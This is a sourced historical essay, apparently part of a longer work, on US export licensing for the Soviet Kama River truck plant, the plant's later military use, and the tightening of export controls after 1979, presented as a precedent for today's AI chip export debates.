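# The Kama River truck plant as a precedent for export controls on civilian technology

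## Why Washington licensed the plant, 1969–1971

The Kama River truck plant, usually known by its Russian abbreviation KamAZ, is a group of factories at Naberezhnye Chelny, about 600 miles east of Moscow. The Soviet government announced the project in October 1969, and over the following decade American, West European and Japanese firms sold it much of its machinery. Some of the trucks went to the Soviet army. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, American critics of trade with Moscow made the plant their standard example of civilian sales that had helped an adversary's military. The example is relevant to today's disputes over exporting AI chips and the machines that make them.

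Soviet planners wanted the plant to produce 150,000 medium and heavy trucks and 250,000 diesel engines a year, with 100,000 of the engines going into other Soviet vehicles. In *The Kama Truck Complex* (1972), the CIA judged the truck output roughly equal to that of all the heavy truck plants in the United States combined. The planners first hoped to buy a Western truck design, then settled for one from the Likhachev works in Moscow. Soviet industry lacked the means to build such a truck in volume. By the CIA's estimate, Soviet machine builders could supply nearly a third of the production equipment, mostly standard machine tools, but not the highly automated lines that mass production required. Moscow therefore spent more than three years looking for a single large foreign truck maker to plan and equip the whole complex.

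### Trade controls and détente

Trucks and the machines that make them are dual-use technology, meaning goods or know-how with both civilian and military uses. For most of the Cold War, Washington was reluctant to sell such things to Moscow. The Senate Finance Committee's staff wrote in *Background Materials Relating to the United States-Soviet Union Commercial Agreements* (1974) that, until the early 1970s, postwar American policy had aimed to keep Moscow from gaining wealth or technology through trade with the West. During the 1960s, American exports to the Soviet Union averaged $58.5 million a year, compared with $2.4 billion from all non-communist countries.

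Part of that gap came from a difference in rules. Since 1949 the United States and its allies had used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on what none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc. Washington added its own controls to the common list, so French or Japanese firms could often sell what American firms could not. American officials therefore had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get a comparable item from another country if the United States refused.

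An American company needed an export licence to sell a controlled item abroad. The licence was government permission to sell to a named buyer, sometimes with conditions, and did not oblige anyone to buy. The Commerce Department issued licences, but in a case as sensitive as Kama it also had to take into account the views of the Defense Department and the White House. Several firms bidding for the same contract would each apply, and many overstated the value. By August 1972 the applications for Kama totalled more than $1.5 billion, although the CIA expected American sales of little more than $200 million.

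Détente, the easing of US–Soviet relations in the 1970s, brought pressure to loosen these rules, but President Nixon moved slowly at first. On 1 March 1971 he postponed any decision on lower tariffs or government export credit for communist countries. He also told officials to oppose congressional moves toward either "only in a very low key way", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the directive.

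### Ford, Mack and Laird's objection

The Kama plant had already embarrassed one American company. In 1970 Henry Ford II, the head of the Ford Motor Company, visited Moscow, where Soviet officials invited him to help build the plant. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird publicly opposed exporting American technology to the Soviet Union while the Soviets were "sending trucks to North Vietnam", Time reported in *Autos*. Ford called an earlier remark by Laird "a gratuitous attack upon my common sense and patriotism", but he dropped the project.

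Laird's complaint was narrower than the one critics made a decade later. He was talking about a war American soldiers were fighting and trucks that other Soviet factories had already built. He said that before Americans gave away truck technology, Moscow should give some indication that it would stop shipping trucks for use on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south. He did not predict in either statement that Kama's own trucks would equip the Soviet army. His objection could therefore weaken as the war wound down, whatever happened to the trucks.

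Moscow looked for other partners. Talks with Daimler-Benz broke down over terms, Renault of France became the likely lead contractor, and on 18 May 1971 Mack Trucks of Allentown, Pennsylvania, signed a preliminary agreement. Business Week (*Mack Trucks Signs Pact with Russia*, 1971) valued the agreement at $700 million in machinery and technology, about six times total US exports to the Soviet Union in 1970. Mack's chairman, Zenon Hansen, preferred to call it a letter of intent. The agreement depended on government approval, with a first deadline of 25 June.

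Mack answered Laird by arguing that a final contract would have required the Soviets to use the trucks only for industry and agriculture inside the Soviet Union. This is an end-use condition, a term of a licence or sale that limits what the buyer may do with the item. Use outside the limit is called diversion. Mack never reached a final contract, so the condition remained an argument made by a company that wanted the business. Reports of the argument also include no explanation of how anyone would have checked where 150,000 trucks a year went.

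The Mack agreement gave the White House a deadline for deciding. In June, Peter Peterson, Nixon's assistant for international economic affairs, drafted a memorandum to the President. It reached Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, with a covering note by Ernest Johnston of the National Security Council staff. Peterson's draft, attached to Johnston (1971), *Henry Ford and the Kama River Project*, proposed telling Henry Ford that the situation had changed and that he was free to resume his contacts. Peterson noted that the domestic politics might be different now that the withdrawal from Vietnam was so far advanced. Johnston disliked the idea of tipping off one businessman about a possible change of policy, though he conceded that Laird's public rebuke made Ford's position unique.

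### The four options

In July Johnston wrote to Kissinger again about the paper that the Commerce Department was preparing for Nixon. Johnston, in *Information Memorandum From Ernest Johnston of the National Security Council Staff*, listed the choices it would contain:

- deny American firms any part in the project, or go on delaying;
- approve some pieces without accepting the whole;
- approve American participation in every part;
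- approve every part, provided the Soviets agreed to buy other American goods as well.

The Pentagon favored refusing the license because it opposed, on security grounds, any relaxation of controls on trade with the Soviet bloc. Johnston warned against asking Nixon to decide before the paper included Laird's views. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who handled Soviet affairs on Kissinger's staff, favored delay. He thought the Soviets already had ample opportunity to buy American goods, including farm products, and he wanted a coherent trade policy for the whole bloc, with the political factors weighed, before anyone acted on individual projects.

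The argument for full approval was mostly economic. Peterson's *Information Memorandum From the President's Assistant for International Economic Affairs* summarised an interagency study of trade with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The study estimated that cutting American controls to the CoCom level would add $260 million to annual exports by 1975. If Washington removed all its unilateral restrictions by the end of 1971, exports to the region in 1975 would reach about $1 billion instead of $440 million, and the surplus in goods would be $400 million instead of $80 million. The Defense representative accepted the estimates but still opposed the policy. Peterson added that the United States had just had a second month of trade deficits and that pressure from business and Congress was growing daily. He thought the commercial benefit from Kama alone might reach $200 million.

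He also told Nixon that the Soviets intended to build the plant with or without American participation. This argument was strong for the plant as a whole but weaker for some of its machinery. The CIA expected West European firms to win the largest share of the orders because they offered lower prices and long-term credit at about 6 percent, and Japanese toolmakers soon won the contract for the heavy presses. But the agency also reported that the Gleason Company of Rochester, New York, had a virtual world monopoly on machinery for axle gears, and that the Soviets considered American automotive production machinery the finest in the world. If Washington had refused, the Soviets would probably still have built a truck plant, but it would have been finished later or been less efficient.

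Under Nixon's stated policy, foreign availability could not justify an export that would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, noted this when writing about another disputed sale of machinery to the Soviet Union. Anyone who argued that the Soviets would get Kama's equipment elsewhere had therefore already judged that the plant's military contribution would not be significant.

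A visiting Soviet trade delegation had suggested the bargain in the fourth option. If Washington agreed to Kama, the Soviets would buy American factories for making furniture and pencil sharpeners. Those purchases would have improved the trade figures without resolving the military question.

The second option, piecemeal approval, suited Kissinger, because every piece not yet approved was something he could still withhold.

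### Approval in pieces

Kissinger explained this in late July 1971 to Gerald Ford, the House Republican leader (no relation to Henry). According to the State Department's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation*, Ford asked when the truck deal would go through. He said one company had $150 million in machine tools at stake, which meant at least two years of guaranteed work for at least 200 people. Kissinger was sympathetic but would not rush. "We need to keep the Russians in line during this phase," he said. He promised to approve parts of the deal as soon as he could, "in time when it will be helpful, but don't tell them that". Nixon had just announced that he would visit China, and Kissinger worried that Moscow might draw back on SALT, the talks on limiting strategic arms.

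Peterson's July memorandum supports Kissinger's account, even though Kissinger was fending off a lobbying call when he gave it and had reasons to make his delay sound like strategy. Peterson told Nixon that Kissinger was handling "the linkage to other negotiations with the Russians", that he accepted that progress in those negotiations came first, and that he was restraining premature enthusiasm for trade within the administration.

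Domestic politics also shaped the first approval. Johnston told Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, which firms would benefit and where they were. Some were in Michigan, though not in Gerald Ford's district, and Senate Republican leader Hugh Scott of Pennsylvania seemed to have "a near-monopoly on this project". Johnston suggested approving part of the plant, such as the foundry, instead of named companies, to reduce the awkwardness of having a president choose between firms in particular places. The State Department's *Between Beijing and Moscow* quotes his reasoning in its source notes.

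Soon afterwards Kissinger gave the news to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kissinger had asked for the meeting to discuss Vietnam, but according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* he opened with Kama. He said that the decision on the foundry was favourable, that it came to about $170 million, and that the rest would need another four to six weeks. Dobrynin replied that Moscow had already taken the foundry for granted. Kissinger retorted that it was a unilateral gesture for which Washington had asked nothing in return. Later in the conversation he asked for Soviet help with Hanoi.

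The Commerce Department approved three licences for the foundry, worth more than $162 million, on 9 August. The next day Dobrynin confirmed that Moscow would receive Nixon for a summit. The timing does not prove that the Soviets agreed to the summit in return for the licences, since they were also reacting to Nixon's opening to China and to progress in the talks on Berlin. Dobrynin's remark about the foundry suggests that they felt little gratitude for the approval.

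Mack, which wanted to supply machine tools, was still waiting for government approval when its last extension ran out on 15 September. It withdrew, giving the lack of approval as the reason. An unnamed official told UPI that the government had not stood in the way and that Mack had failed to supply information the Commerce Department had asked for. The CIA later said Mack had recognised that the project was too large and complex, and needed too much technical and financial help, for any single firm to take on. These accounts can all be partly true, but Kissinger's delay did use up most of the time Mack had.

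The collapse changed how the project was organized more than it changed its prospects. Moscow stopped looking for one lead contractor and bought plant by plant, which suited Washington's habit of approving exports piece by piece. In October the Commerce Department cleared another $280 million in foundry equipment for about ten companies, bringing the total to about $442 million. Officials told reporters that actual purchases might be little more than a tenth of that.

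The last step in 1971 was tied to a trip by Commerce Secretary Maurice Stans, who was due in Moscow in late November and wanted the pending Kama applications approved before he left. Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger that neither Defense nor the Atomic Energy Commission objected. On 15 November Kissinger told Stans that Nixon had approved the department's recommendations, subject to the conditions governing the actual export. The terms of such conditions on military use became important only after 1979. Kissinger kept his leverage, because future Kama applications were still to go to the White House for foreign policy reasons, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the trip records.

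### What officials knew about military use

Officials could see without secret intelligence that an army can use heavy trucks. Laird had said so publicly in 1970 about North Vietnam, and Mack's offer of a civilian-use clause shows that the company expected the question. Yet none of the four options depended on how the Soviets would use the trucks, and the memoranda by Peterson and Johnston contain no estimate of how many the Soviet army might take. The released version of the CIA's August 1972 progress report has no such estimate either, though it gives the number of pouring lines in the foundry and of apartments finished each year.

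Someone may still have made a military case against Kama. The State Department's *Index* to its documents on foreign economic policy lists about a dozen on the project, but at least one important paper is missing. On 22 June 1971 Laird sent Nixon a memorandum that Johnston thought the President had to take into account, and the department's editors could not find it. If a senior official set out the military case that summer, it was most likely in that memorandum. Sonnenfeldt's note also does not explain why Defense had stopped objecting by November. The Pentagon may have judged the military risk small, the withdrawal from Vietnam may have removed Laird's original reason for objecting, or he may have lost the argument.

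### Government credit

The 1971 licences allowed American firms to sell but did not provide financing. As late as August 1972 the Export-Import Bank (Eximbank), the US government's lender for exports, was not backing sales to the Soviet Union, while France had extended $216 million in credit for Kama purchases and Italy $129 million. The law barred Eximbank from financing sales to communist countries unless the President found them to be in the national interest. On 18 October 1972 Nixon signed such a finding, which covered the Soviet Union in general and did not mention Kama. The same day Peterson, by then Commerce Secretary, accepted the terms for a Soviet office in New York to make purchases for the plant, with a staff of up to sixteen.

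The loan followed in March 1973. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *U.S.-Soviet Loans Signed* that the Soviets would pay 10 percent of an estimated $192 million in cash, and that Eximbank and Chase Manhattan would lend the rest in equal shares over twelve years, with repayment starting in 1977. Eximbank charged 6 percent, while large American banks charged their best corporate customers 6¾ percent, according to the agency's *Export-Import Bank to Sign Accords with USSR Totaling Approximately $202 M*. The Senate Finance Committee's table of February 1974 gives larger figures for Kama: an Eximbank loan of $153.95 million towards $342.12 million of American goods and services. Eximbank's share is 45 percent in both accounts. The Senate table is the better guide to the size of the commitment because it came from the bank itself. By its figures, Kama accounted for more than three-fifths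 of all the credit Eximbank had approved for the Soviet Union by that date.

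## What the West supplied and what the Soviet army received

By the mid-1970s, Soviet purchasing offices in New York and Paris had negotiated contracts for the Kama plant worth nearly $1.3 billion, about $500 million of it with American firms. These estimates come from the CIA's *Truck Production at the Soviet Kama River Plant* (1985), a secret study that the agency released with deletions in 2010. The CIA had almost nine years of production to study, so it could address two questions that officials had left open in 1971: how much the Western equipment helped and how many trucks the Soviet army took.

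The contract total is rough. The analysts listed contracts worth about $757 million and estimated the other $505 million, which includes about two-thirds of the American share. Three years earlier, the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) had put American and West European sales to Kama at more than $1.5 billion, without listing the contracts.

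Foundry equipment made up 70 percent of the listed American contracts by value. The two largest contracts overall went to firms outside the United States. One, worth $250 million, covered the design and installation of the engine plant. The other, worth $171.8 million, went to Liebherr and Hüller of West Germany for the transmission plant. Gleason had a near-monopoly on axle-gear machinery but sold only $10.1 million of equipment, less than 1 percent of the total. A contract's price was therefore a poor indication of how easily Moscow could have found another supplier.

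### The equipment

Swindell-Dressler, an American engineering firm, designed three of the plant's four foundries, and Soviet engineers designed the fourth. Henry Ford had dropped the project, but the Soviets chose Swindell-Dressler because it had laid out a Ford foundry that greatly impressed them.

The CIA's *Role of Foreign Technology in the Development of the Motor Vehicle Industry* (1979) describes this work in detail. A rotating team of 70 Soviet engineers supervised the design in the United States. A purchasing team of nearly 100 insisted on training for every piece of equipment, with classroom lessons, videotaped lectures and visits to plants that already used it. The basic design took a year and about 500 drawings, partly because the equipment had to fit inside a two-story building that Soviet crews had already begun.

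The finished foundries were highly automated, with a central IBM 370 computer to control them. Ingersoll-Rand supplied the original engine assembly line, which CIA analysts considered unique in the world for its size, speed and automation. On the truck assembly lines, each chassis rode on a flatcar, so workers could build different models at the same time without resetting the line. This suited a plant that would later make both civilian and army trucks.

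### Five years sooner

The CIA judged in 1985 that Western equipment and engineering help had brought the plant into production at least five years earlier than Soviet industry could have managed alone. The released text supports this estimate only with the agency's long-held view that Soviet machine builders could not have supplied such advanced equipment, and gives no calculation.

The CIA's estimate of a five-year delay assumed no help from any Western country. The CIA did not estimate the delay from an American refusal alone, which would probably have been shorter. Critics of the American licences therefore could not properly attribute all five years to American help.

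Soviet engineers designed the KamAZ truck, planned the plant and built its shops. Robert Fraser, the retired CIA researcher who wrote the 1979 study, thought they imported machinery because Soviet toolmakers lacked the capacity for so large and urgent a project, not because the engineers failed to understand the technology. He disagreed with Western scholars such as Antony Sutton and George Holliday, who had argued that the Soviet motor industry could not keep up with the West on its own.

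Fraser's most useful evidence is an earlier American refusal. In 1961 the Soviets tried to buy American equipment for machining a new V-8 truck engine at the Likhachev works in Moscow. Washington denied the licences, Soviet toolmakers took over the job, and the works was making the engine by 1963. So a refusal did not always delay the Soviets much. But this case involved one engine at an existing factory, whereas Kama needed foundries, forges, presses and engine lines all at once.

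The two CIA studies agree on the main point, since Fraser also thought that the purchases had saved Moscow time. Gustafson (1981) took the same view in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and called a saving of time "undoubtedly the most valuable commodity transferred" at Kama. However, his account of the plant relies on a long quotation from Fraser, so it adds little independent support.

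Gustafson added an argument about absorption, a buyer's ability to run, maintain, copy and spread imported technology. He compared trucks with chemicals. Soviet industry had almost no experience of plastics and synthetic fibers when it began to import Western chemical plants, and after twenty years it still depended on them. Soviet truck makers already had considerable skill and could combine it with what they bought. Gustafson concluded that the more skilled a buyer already is, the more it gains from an imported technology, but the harder it is to stop with export controls.

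### Trouble running the machines

Kama turned out to be a less convincing example of successful absorption than Fraser and Gustafson had expected. The CIA collected a long list of failures there:

- Workers split a line for making one type of brake shoe so that it would make two. The line broke down in 1979, after three years.
- The plant bought 86 automatic riveting machines for about $3.2 million. Abuse, vandalism and theft of parts put most of them out of action within two years.
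- American fire-protection systems for the computer rooms arrived in 1978 and stood outdoors until October 1979. Water had by then ruined so much that the plant had to reorder 80 percent of the electrical components.
- Unskilled operators got only half the expected output from the automatic forges that were running.

Staff turnover made these problems worse. Between 1976 and 1979, 39,000 workers came to the plant and left, many because they could not find housing. Soviet planners had expected the plant to reach its full capacity of 150,000 trucks a year by the late 1970s or early 1980s. It made about 105,000 in 1984, and the CIA did not expect it to reach capacity until about 1990.

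The analysts were not entirely consistent about how bad this was. They wrote that they could not be certain Kama had performed worse than was usual for Western equipment in Soviet hands, but concluded that it had done worse than other major projects, including the Volga car plant that Fiat had helped to build. Their evidence also leans toward breakdowns noticed by visiting Western technicians and the Soviet press, who had little to report about a line that ran well. The production figures are a better test, and they show that the plant ran years late but still produced trucks in very large numbers.

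Fraser warned in 1979 against making too much of early trouble at a new plant with inexperienced workers, but the trouble lasted longer than he expected. He was more accurate in predicting that Soviet toolmakers would supply most of the plant's second stage. According to the Soviet press, they supplied nearly all of it. The second stage included the assembly line that the CIA believed built the army's off-road truck. Soviet industry therefore seems to have equipped much of that line, although the truck depended on castings, engines and axles from shops that Western firms had equipped.

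### How many trucks the army took

From 1976 to 1980 Kama made only two basic models, the 5320 and the 5410, both highway trucks mainly for civilian use. In 1981 it added the 4310, an off-road version of the 5320 with all-wheel drive. Soviet officials said its main users would be farms and industries in remote areas, but the CIA believed it was designed primarily for the army. Military versions of Soviet trucks usually had winches, reinforced frames, sealed electrical equipment for crossing deep water, and tires that the driver could inflate from the cab.

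This followed a normal Soviet sequence. A factory would make the highway model first and sell the army a limited number, then start making the off-road version for the army three to five years later. By then, civilian production had allowed the factory to correct many of the defects and bring down the cost.

The CIA estimated that about 14,000 KamAZ trucks, or roughly 5 percent of output, went to the Soviet military in 1976–81. The source of that figure is redacted in the released study. All the trucks were highway models, and the army used them mainly for supply work in rear areas. The agency had no comparable figure for the years after 1981 and worked from assumptions, including for 1985, when it expected the plant to make 115,000 trucks.

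| Step | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first assembly line | 75,000 | 75,000 | Estimated capacity |
| Army's 5 percent of that output | 3,750 | 3,750 | Assumes the 1976–81 share continued |
| Output of the second line | 40,000 | 40,000 | The remainder of 115,000 |
| 4310s among them (60–90 percent) | 24,000 | 36,000 | Assumption |
| 4310s going to the army (55–75 percent) | 13,200 | 27,000 | Assumption drawn from other off-road trucks |
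| Total for the army | 16,950 | 30,750 | Sum of the two army figures |

The result, about 17,000 to 31,000 trucks, is close to the CIA's published range of 17,000 to 32,000. Counting 5 percent of the second line's highway trucks would add at most 800. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the two percentages for the 4310, neither of which the analysts had observed directly. They also assumed that the first line made no 4310s.

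The same method gave 31,000 to 53,000 trucks for 1982–84. With the earlier 14,000, the total by the end of 1984 was between 45,000 and 65,000. Most of those deliveries came after the invasion of Afghanistan and after Washington had begun to tighten its controls.

The CIA had one physical check on its estimate of the army's share of the trucks. A separate secured area took up about a tenth of the plant's rail yard, and in early 1985 it held 15 to 20 percent of the trucks in the yard. The trucks in this area were all 4310s or a related tractor truck, in the same shade, probably olive drab. Their share of the yard fits the lower part of the CIA's range for the year, which works out to 15 to 27 percent of output. But the evidence came from one yard at one time, and the army's highway trucks were apparently kept elsewhere. The analysts claimed only that the yard confirmed the order of magnitude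 of their estimate.

They thought that at full capacity the plant would send the military 30,000 to 45,000 trucks a year, or 20 to 30 percent of its output. The Soviet armed forces already took about that share of all the trucks the country made. By this estimate, Kama was becoming an ordinary Soviet truck plant with the army as a large regular customer, rather than a disguised military plant or the purely civilian factory some had described in the early 1970s.

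### What the trucks added

The main gain was that supply units could carry more. When an 8-ton KamAZ-5320, a highway truck that looked civilian, replaced a 5-ton truck, the unit could move about 60 percent more cargo without extra drivers, fuel or maintenance. The KamAZ-4310, built for military use, could drive off-road but carried only 5 tons. It increased capacity somewhat when it replaced a 3.5- or 4.5-ton truck, but not when it replaced another 5-ton truck.

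By 1983 about 65 percent of the trucks in use in Soviet motor transport units in East Germany were KamAZ models. These nearly 3,000 trucks provided almost three-quarters of the units' carrying capacity. The units were among the forces facing NATO, and their reliance on KamAZ trucks is the strongest evidence that the Kama plant mattered to the Soviet military.

The plant also made engines for other factories. Both the 1979 and 1985 studies list the Ural-4320, a truck from the Urals, among the vehicles with KamAZ engines. The CIA's figure of 45,000 to 65,000 covers only complete KamAZ trucks, so it excludes any such trucks that went to the army. Some reports also mentioned 12-cylinder engines for armored vehicles. The CIA accepted that the foundry had cast some, probably as an experiment, but did not think regular production had begun.

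Civilian deliveries could also help the army. When a haulage fleet received a new KamAZ, it had less need for a truck from the Likhachev or Ural works, so planners could send that truck to a military unit instead. No one has quantified this effect. Gustafson doubted the general argument that imports freed Soviet resources for the military. Soviet military spending had grown steadily whether trade rose or fell, which suggested to him that the armed forces got what they needed first and civilians got the rest. Some Western experts also estimated that each ruble of imported equipment required about five rubles of Soviet investment to make it work.

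If Gustafson was right, the army would have had its trucks even without Kama, and farms and building sites would have gone short. Kama would then have given the army better trucks more than additional ones. The estimate of 45,000 to 65,000 counts the trucks Kama delivered, but without the plant the army would probably have been short by considerably fewer.

### KamAZ trucks in Afghanistan

The first public report came within days of the invasion. Farnsworth (1980), in *Soviet Is Using Trucks U.S. Technology Built in Afghan Operations*, described a confidential Commerce Department memorandum dated 31 December 1979. Homer Moyer, acting secretary that day, wrote in it that Kama trucks were with Soviet forces in Afghanistan, citing the CIA. The New York Times article gives neither the number of trucks nor what they were doing. Farnsworth added that the American agreement on the plant did not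 restrict the use of its trucks. If so, their presence in Afghanistan broke no condition and was not diversion in the strict sense.

Trucks were essential to the Soviet campaign in Afghanistan. The CIA's *Soviet Logistics Buildup at Army Field Supply Base, Kushka, USSR* (1981) traced the supply route by rail to the border areas around Termez and Kushka, where Soviet troops moved the cargo onto the roads. American analysts of overhead imagery counted KamAZ trucks at Pol-e Khomri, the main base in the northeast, south of Termez.

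According to the CIA's *Soviet Supply Base at Pol-E Khomri, Afghanistan* (1980), a motor transport regiment at the base had about 100 KamAZ-53202s, a version of the 5320 highway truck, along with more than 200 fuel trucks and about 100 other cargo trucks. Most of the KamAZ trucks had large storage tanks in their cargo beds, and the analysts thought they were probably hauling fuel. This work was important because the base held over a third of the Soviet field fuel storage the CIA had identified in the country. But the count covers only one base, and the regiment's camp dated only from late February 1980, two months after the invasion.

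In 1982 the CIA wrote of "large numbers" of Kama trucks with Soviet forces in Afghanistan, but again gave no count. The 1985 study includes a count for East Germany but none for Afghanistan. There appears to be no public count of the Kama trucks used in the invasion itself.

The delivery estimates set a rough limit on how many Kama trucks the army had. The plant made 202,000 trucks from 1976 to 1980. If the army took 5 percent each year, it had about 10,000 across all its forces by the end of 1980, and fewer when the invasion of Afghanistan began a year earlier. All of them were highway models, because the 4310 did not yet exist.

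Popular accounts go well beyond this. *Technology Transfers to the Soviets*, a column on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, says that trucks from the "U.S.-built Kama plant" carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan. Some may have done so, but the imagery is evidence only that they hauled fuel there months later. The column also says American companies sold Kama more than $1.5 billion of equipment and engineering data, about three times the CIA's 1985 estimate of the American share. The amount matches the agency's 1982 figure for American and West European sales combined.

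### The plant and the war in Ukraine

KamAZ is still Russia's largest truck maker, and its military sales are again hard to count. *Russia’s KamAZ Sees Nearly Half of Output Shift to Defense Orders*, published by The Moscow Times in February 2026, compared the company's reported sales with new traffic police registrations, which exclude military vehicles. KamAZ reported selling about 38,400 trucks in 2025, of which about 18,300, or nearly 48 percent, did not appear in the civilian register. The gap was 18 percent in 2021, the last year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and about 30 percent in 2024.

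Some of the missing trucks went abroad and some were still with dealers, and an industry analyst regarded a gap of 15 to 20 percent as normal for those reasons. Subtracting that normal gap leaves roughly 11,000 to 13,000 trucks in 2025 that exports and unsold stock would not ordinarily explain. The military figure could be higher, because the normal gap may itself include peacetime army purchases. One KamAZ dealer supported the larger estimate, telling the newspaper that "half of current production now goes on 'black plates'", the plates that Russian military vehicles carry.

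Even the larger estimate is well below the 30,000 to 45,000 trucks a year that the CIA once expected the plant to send the Soviet military. The army's share of output has risen, but KamAZ now sells little more than a third as many trucks as it made in 1984.

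## How the plant became a case for tighter controls, 1979–1985

American officials were already arguing about Kama when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. Congress had rewritten the export law three months earlier, although the usual account is that Washington tightened it after the invasion revealed that the Soviet army had Kama trucks. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, cites defense and intelligence officials who said the government had known since 1977 that Kama products were going to military use, though not on what scale.

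### The argument before the invasion

In 1976 a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon made the case for a new kind of control. The group, a Defense Science Board task force led by J. Fred Bucy of the electronics company Texas Instruments, argued in what became known as the Bucy report that Washington should worry less about finished products and more about the know-how for designing and manufacturing them. A country that learns to make a machine can build more of them and improve the design. The task force therefore saw the most risk in sales of whole factories that included training for the buyer's engineers. It also doubted that a buyer's promises about end use could control knowledge after the sale.

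Kama partly fitted this description, because an American firm had designed most of its foundries and suppliers had trained Soviet staff. But Bucy's group had studied fields such as jet engines and solid-state electronics, in which the United States had a military lead. No such lead depended on heavy trucks. Kama's critics could use the report to argue against selling factories in general, but it contained no finding against Kama itself.

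In May 1979 a House Armed Services subcommittee examined the Kama plant. Phyllis Schlafly's *Lawsuit to Discover Technology Shipments* describes two hearings, the first closed. Schlafly opposed technology sales to the Soviet Union, and her account is second-hand. She reports that Hans Heymann of the CIA testified that Kama was making assault vehicles and armored personnel carriers as well as "military trucks."

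The claim about armored vehicles appears to have been wrong. In 1985 the CIA believed that Kama made no military vehicles except trucks, and no engines for personnel carriers or tanks. According to OTA, American experts thought a Kama engine might suit a light armored vehicle, and remarks about engines in a closed hearing could have been misreported outside it as remarks about vehicles. The phrase "military trucks" was also imprecise, because in 1979 the plant made only highway models, some of which went to the army.

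A week after Heymann, Lawrence Brady, a senior official in the Commerce Department's licensing office, told the same subcommittee that the control system was "a total shambles". He said the administration had refused only 200 to 300 of more than 7,000 applications (about 3 to 4 percent) for sales to the Soviet bloc in the previous year, and only because the Pentagon had objected. That rate understates how much the controls restricted trade, because companies had little reason to apply for licences they did not expect to get. Brady also complained of a record backlog. GAO (1979) had lent this complaint some support in March, reporting that the system was overly complex and had no effective structure for making policy.

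Exporters disliked the system for the opposite reason. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Export Administration Act Amendments of 1979* (1979), Representative Don Bonker of Washington blamed licensing delays for much of the country's lost export business. Congress tried to satisfy both sides. The Senate bill took up Bucy's approach by giving priority to goods and know-how critical to military systems, which the Defense Department would identify. It barred regulators from assuming that effective safeguards against diversion were possible and from accepting an exporter's unsupported word that a foreign rival sold the same thing. The House passed its version on 25 September, and President Carter signed the Export Administration Act four days later.

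The Act and its concern with know-how therefore did not result from the invasion. The list of critical technologies, however, did little to restrain trade with Kama. In 1983 officials were still disputing its contents, and OTA thought it unlikely to be useful in the near future. Much simpler measures, introduced after the invasion, stopped American sales to the plant.

### The diversion charge

Late in 1979, by OTA's dating, Brady told a congressional committee that Moscow was violating American export controls by diverting Kama trucks to military uses. Representative Robert Lagomarsino of California had told the House that, under its bill, further exports would stop if a buyer diverted technology to significant military use, and would not resume until the diversion ended. If Commerce had accepted Brady's charge, it might therefore have had to cut Kama off even without the invasion of Afghanistan.

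The Secretary of Commerce rejected the charge. The Kama licences had contained no end-use stipulations, so the Soviets had not violated them. The computer licence restricted only the capability of the equipment.

The department was defending its own decisions, but other evidence supports its account. Farnsworth also reported that the American agreement did not restrict how the trucks could be used. The civilian-use clause that Mack had described in 1971 was in a contract that Mack never signed. Nixon's approval that November came with conditions on the actual export, but if any of them had reserved the trucks for civilians, Brady would have had every reason to quote it.

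GAO's *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) describes how officials tried to prevent one kind of diversion at Kama. In 1975 an American manufacturer wanted to sell the plant a large computer system to run the foundry. Officials feared that the Soviets would use its spare capacity for weapons research. A task force led by the Defense Department drew up ten safeguards, which relied on company staff staying at the site for four or five years and reporting on the computer's use. The company refused to let its employees collect this information for the US government, because the Soviets might accuse them of espionage. Under the compromise, a Kama representative would send monthly reports to the American embassy in Moscow, and the company would countersign them.

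These safeguards covered computer time and training, not trucks. GAO could not confirm that all of them were in the final licence, because Commerce could not find it. The licence probably contained no rule about trucks, since nothing in GAO's account of the negotiations concerned them. On this evidence, the army's use of Kama trucks was not diversion in the strict sense. Brady's charge is correct only if "diversion" includes any military benefit from civilian trade.

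Critics had a stronger case against what the department had told the public. In 1977 the columnist M. Stanton Evans asked the department which firms had licences to sell to the Soviet Union and what the licences covered. Brady himself turned down the request. When Evans appealed, Commerce Secretary Juanita Kreps also refused, but assured him that the department checked each transaction to ensure the export "will be used for peaceful purposes", as Schlafly quotes her. The Kama licences contained no end-use condition, so the department could not enforce that assurance once the machinery had arrived.

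At a hearing in March 1980, after the invasion, Lagomarsino said that "obviously some mistakes have been made" and called for an examination of where Washington had gone wrong (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Review of Implementation of Basket II of the Helsinki Final Act*, 1980). His complaint did not depend on Soviet cheating, and it fits the documents better than Brady's charge does. The government had licensed a truck plant without limiting who could have the trucks, although it would have struggled to enforce such a limit.

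In 1972 Commerce also licensed the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. GAO, which does not name the company, found that all the reviewing officials knew the machines would probably ease Soviet military shortages of such bearings. Four months before the approval, an interagency committee had unanimously recommended refusing the license. Commerce then sent a technician to a Swiss factory, where he watched American and Swiss grinders work side by side and judged them comparable. The Defense Department withdrew its objection without addressing whether the Swiss could be persuaded not to sell.

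The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale, by contrast, was illegal. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold a Leningrad shipyard computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the controls. CoCom rules barred the sale, so the companies described the equipment as something simpler on their export papers. The case became public in 1987. Better enforcement might have stopped that sale, but it could not have stopped Bryant's or the sales to Kama, because the government had approved them. Officials examined the military use of the bearings closely in Bryant's case, but the surviving White House memoranda of 1971 contain no estimate of how many Kama trucks the army might take.

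### What the invasion changed

The Commerce memorandum of 31 December 1979 that reported Kama trucks in Afghanistan went to a cabinet-level panel, which had to decide whether to revoke two licences for spare parts for the plant's computers. In early January the government went much further. It suspended all outstanding validated licences, the kind that covers a specific sale, for exports to the Soviet Union and stopped processing new applications.

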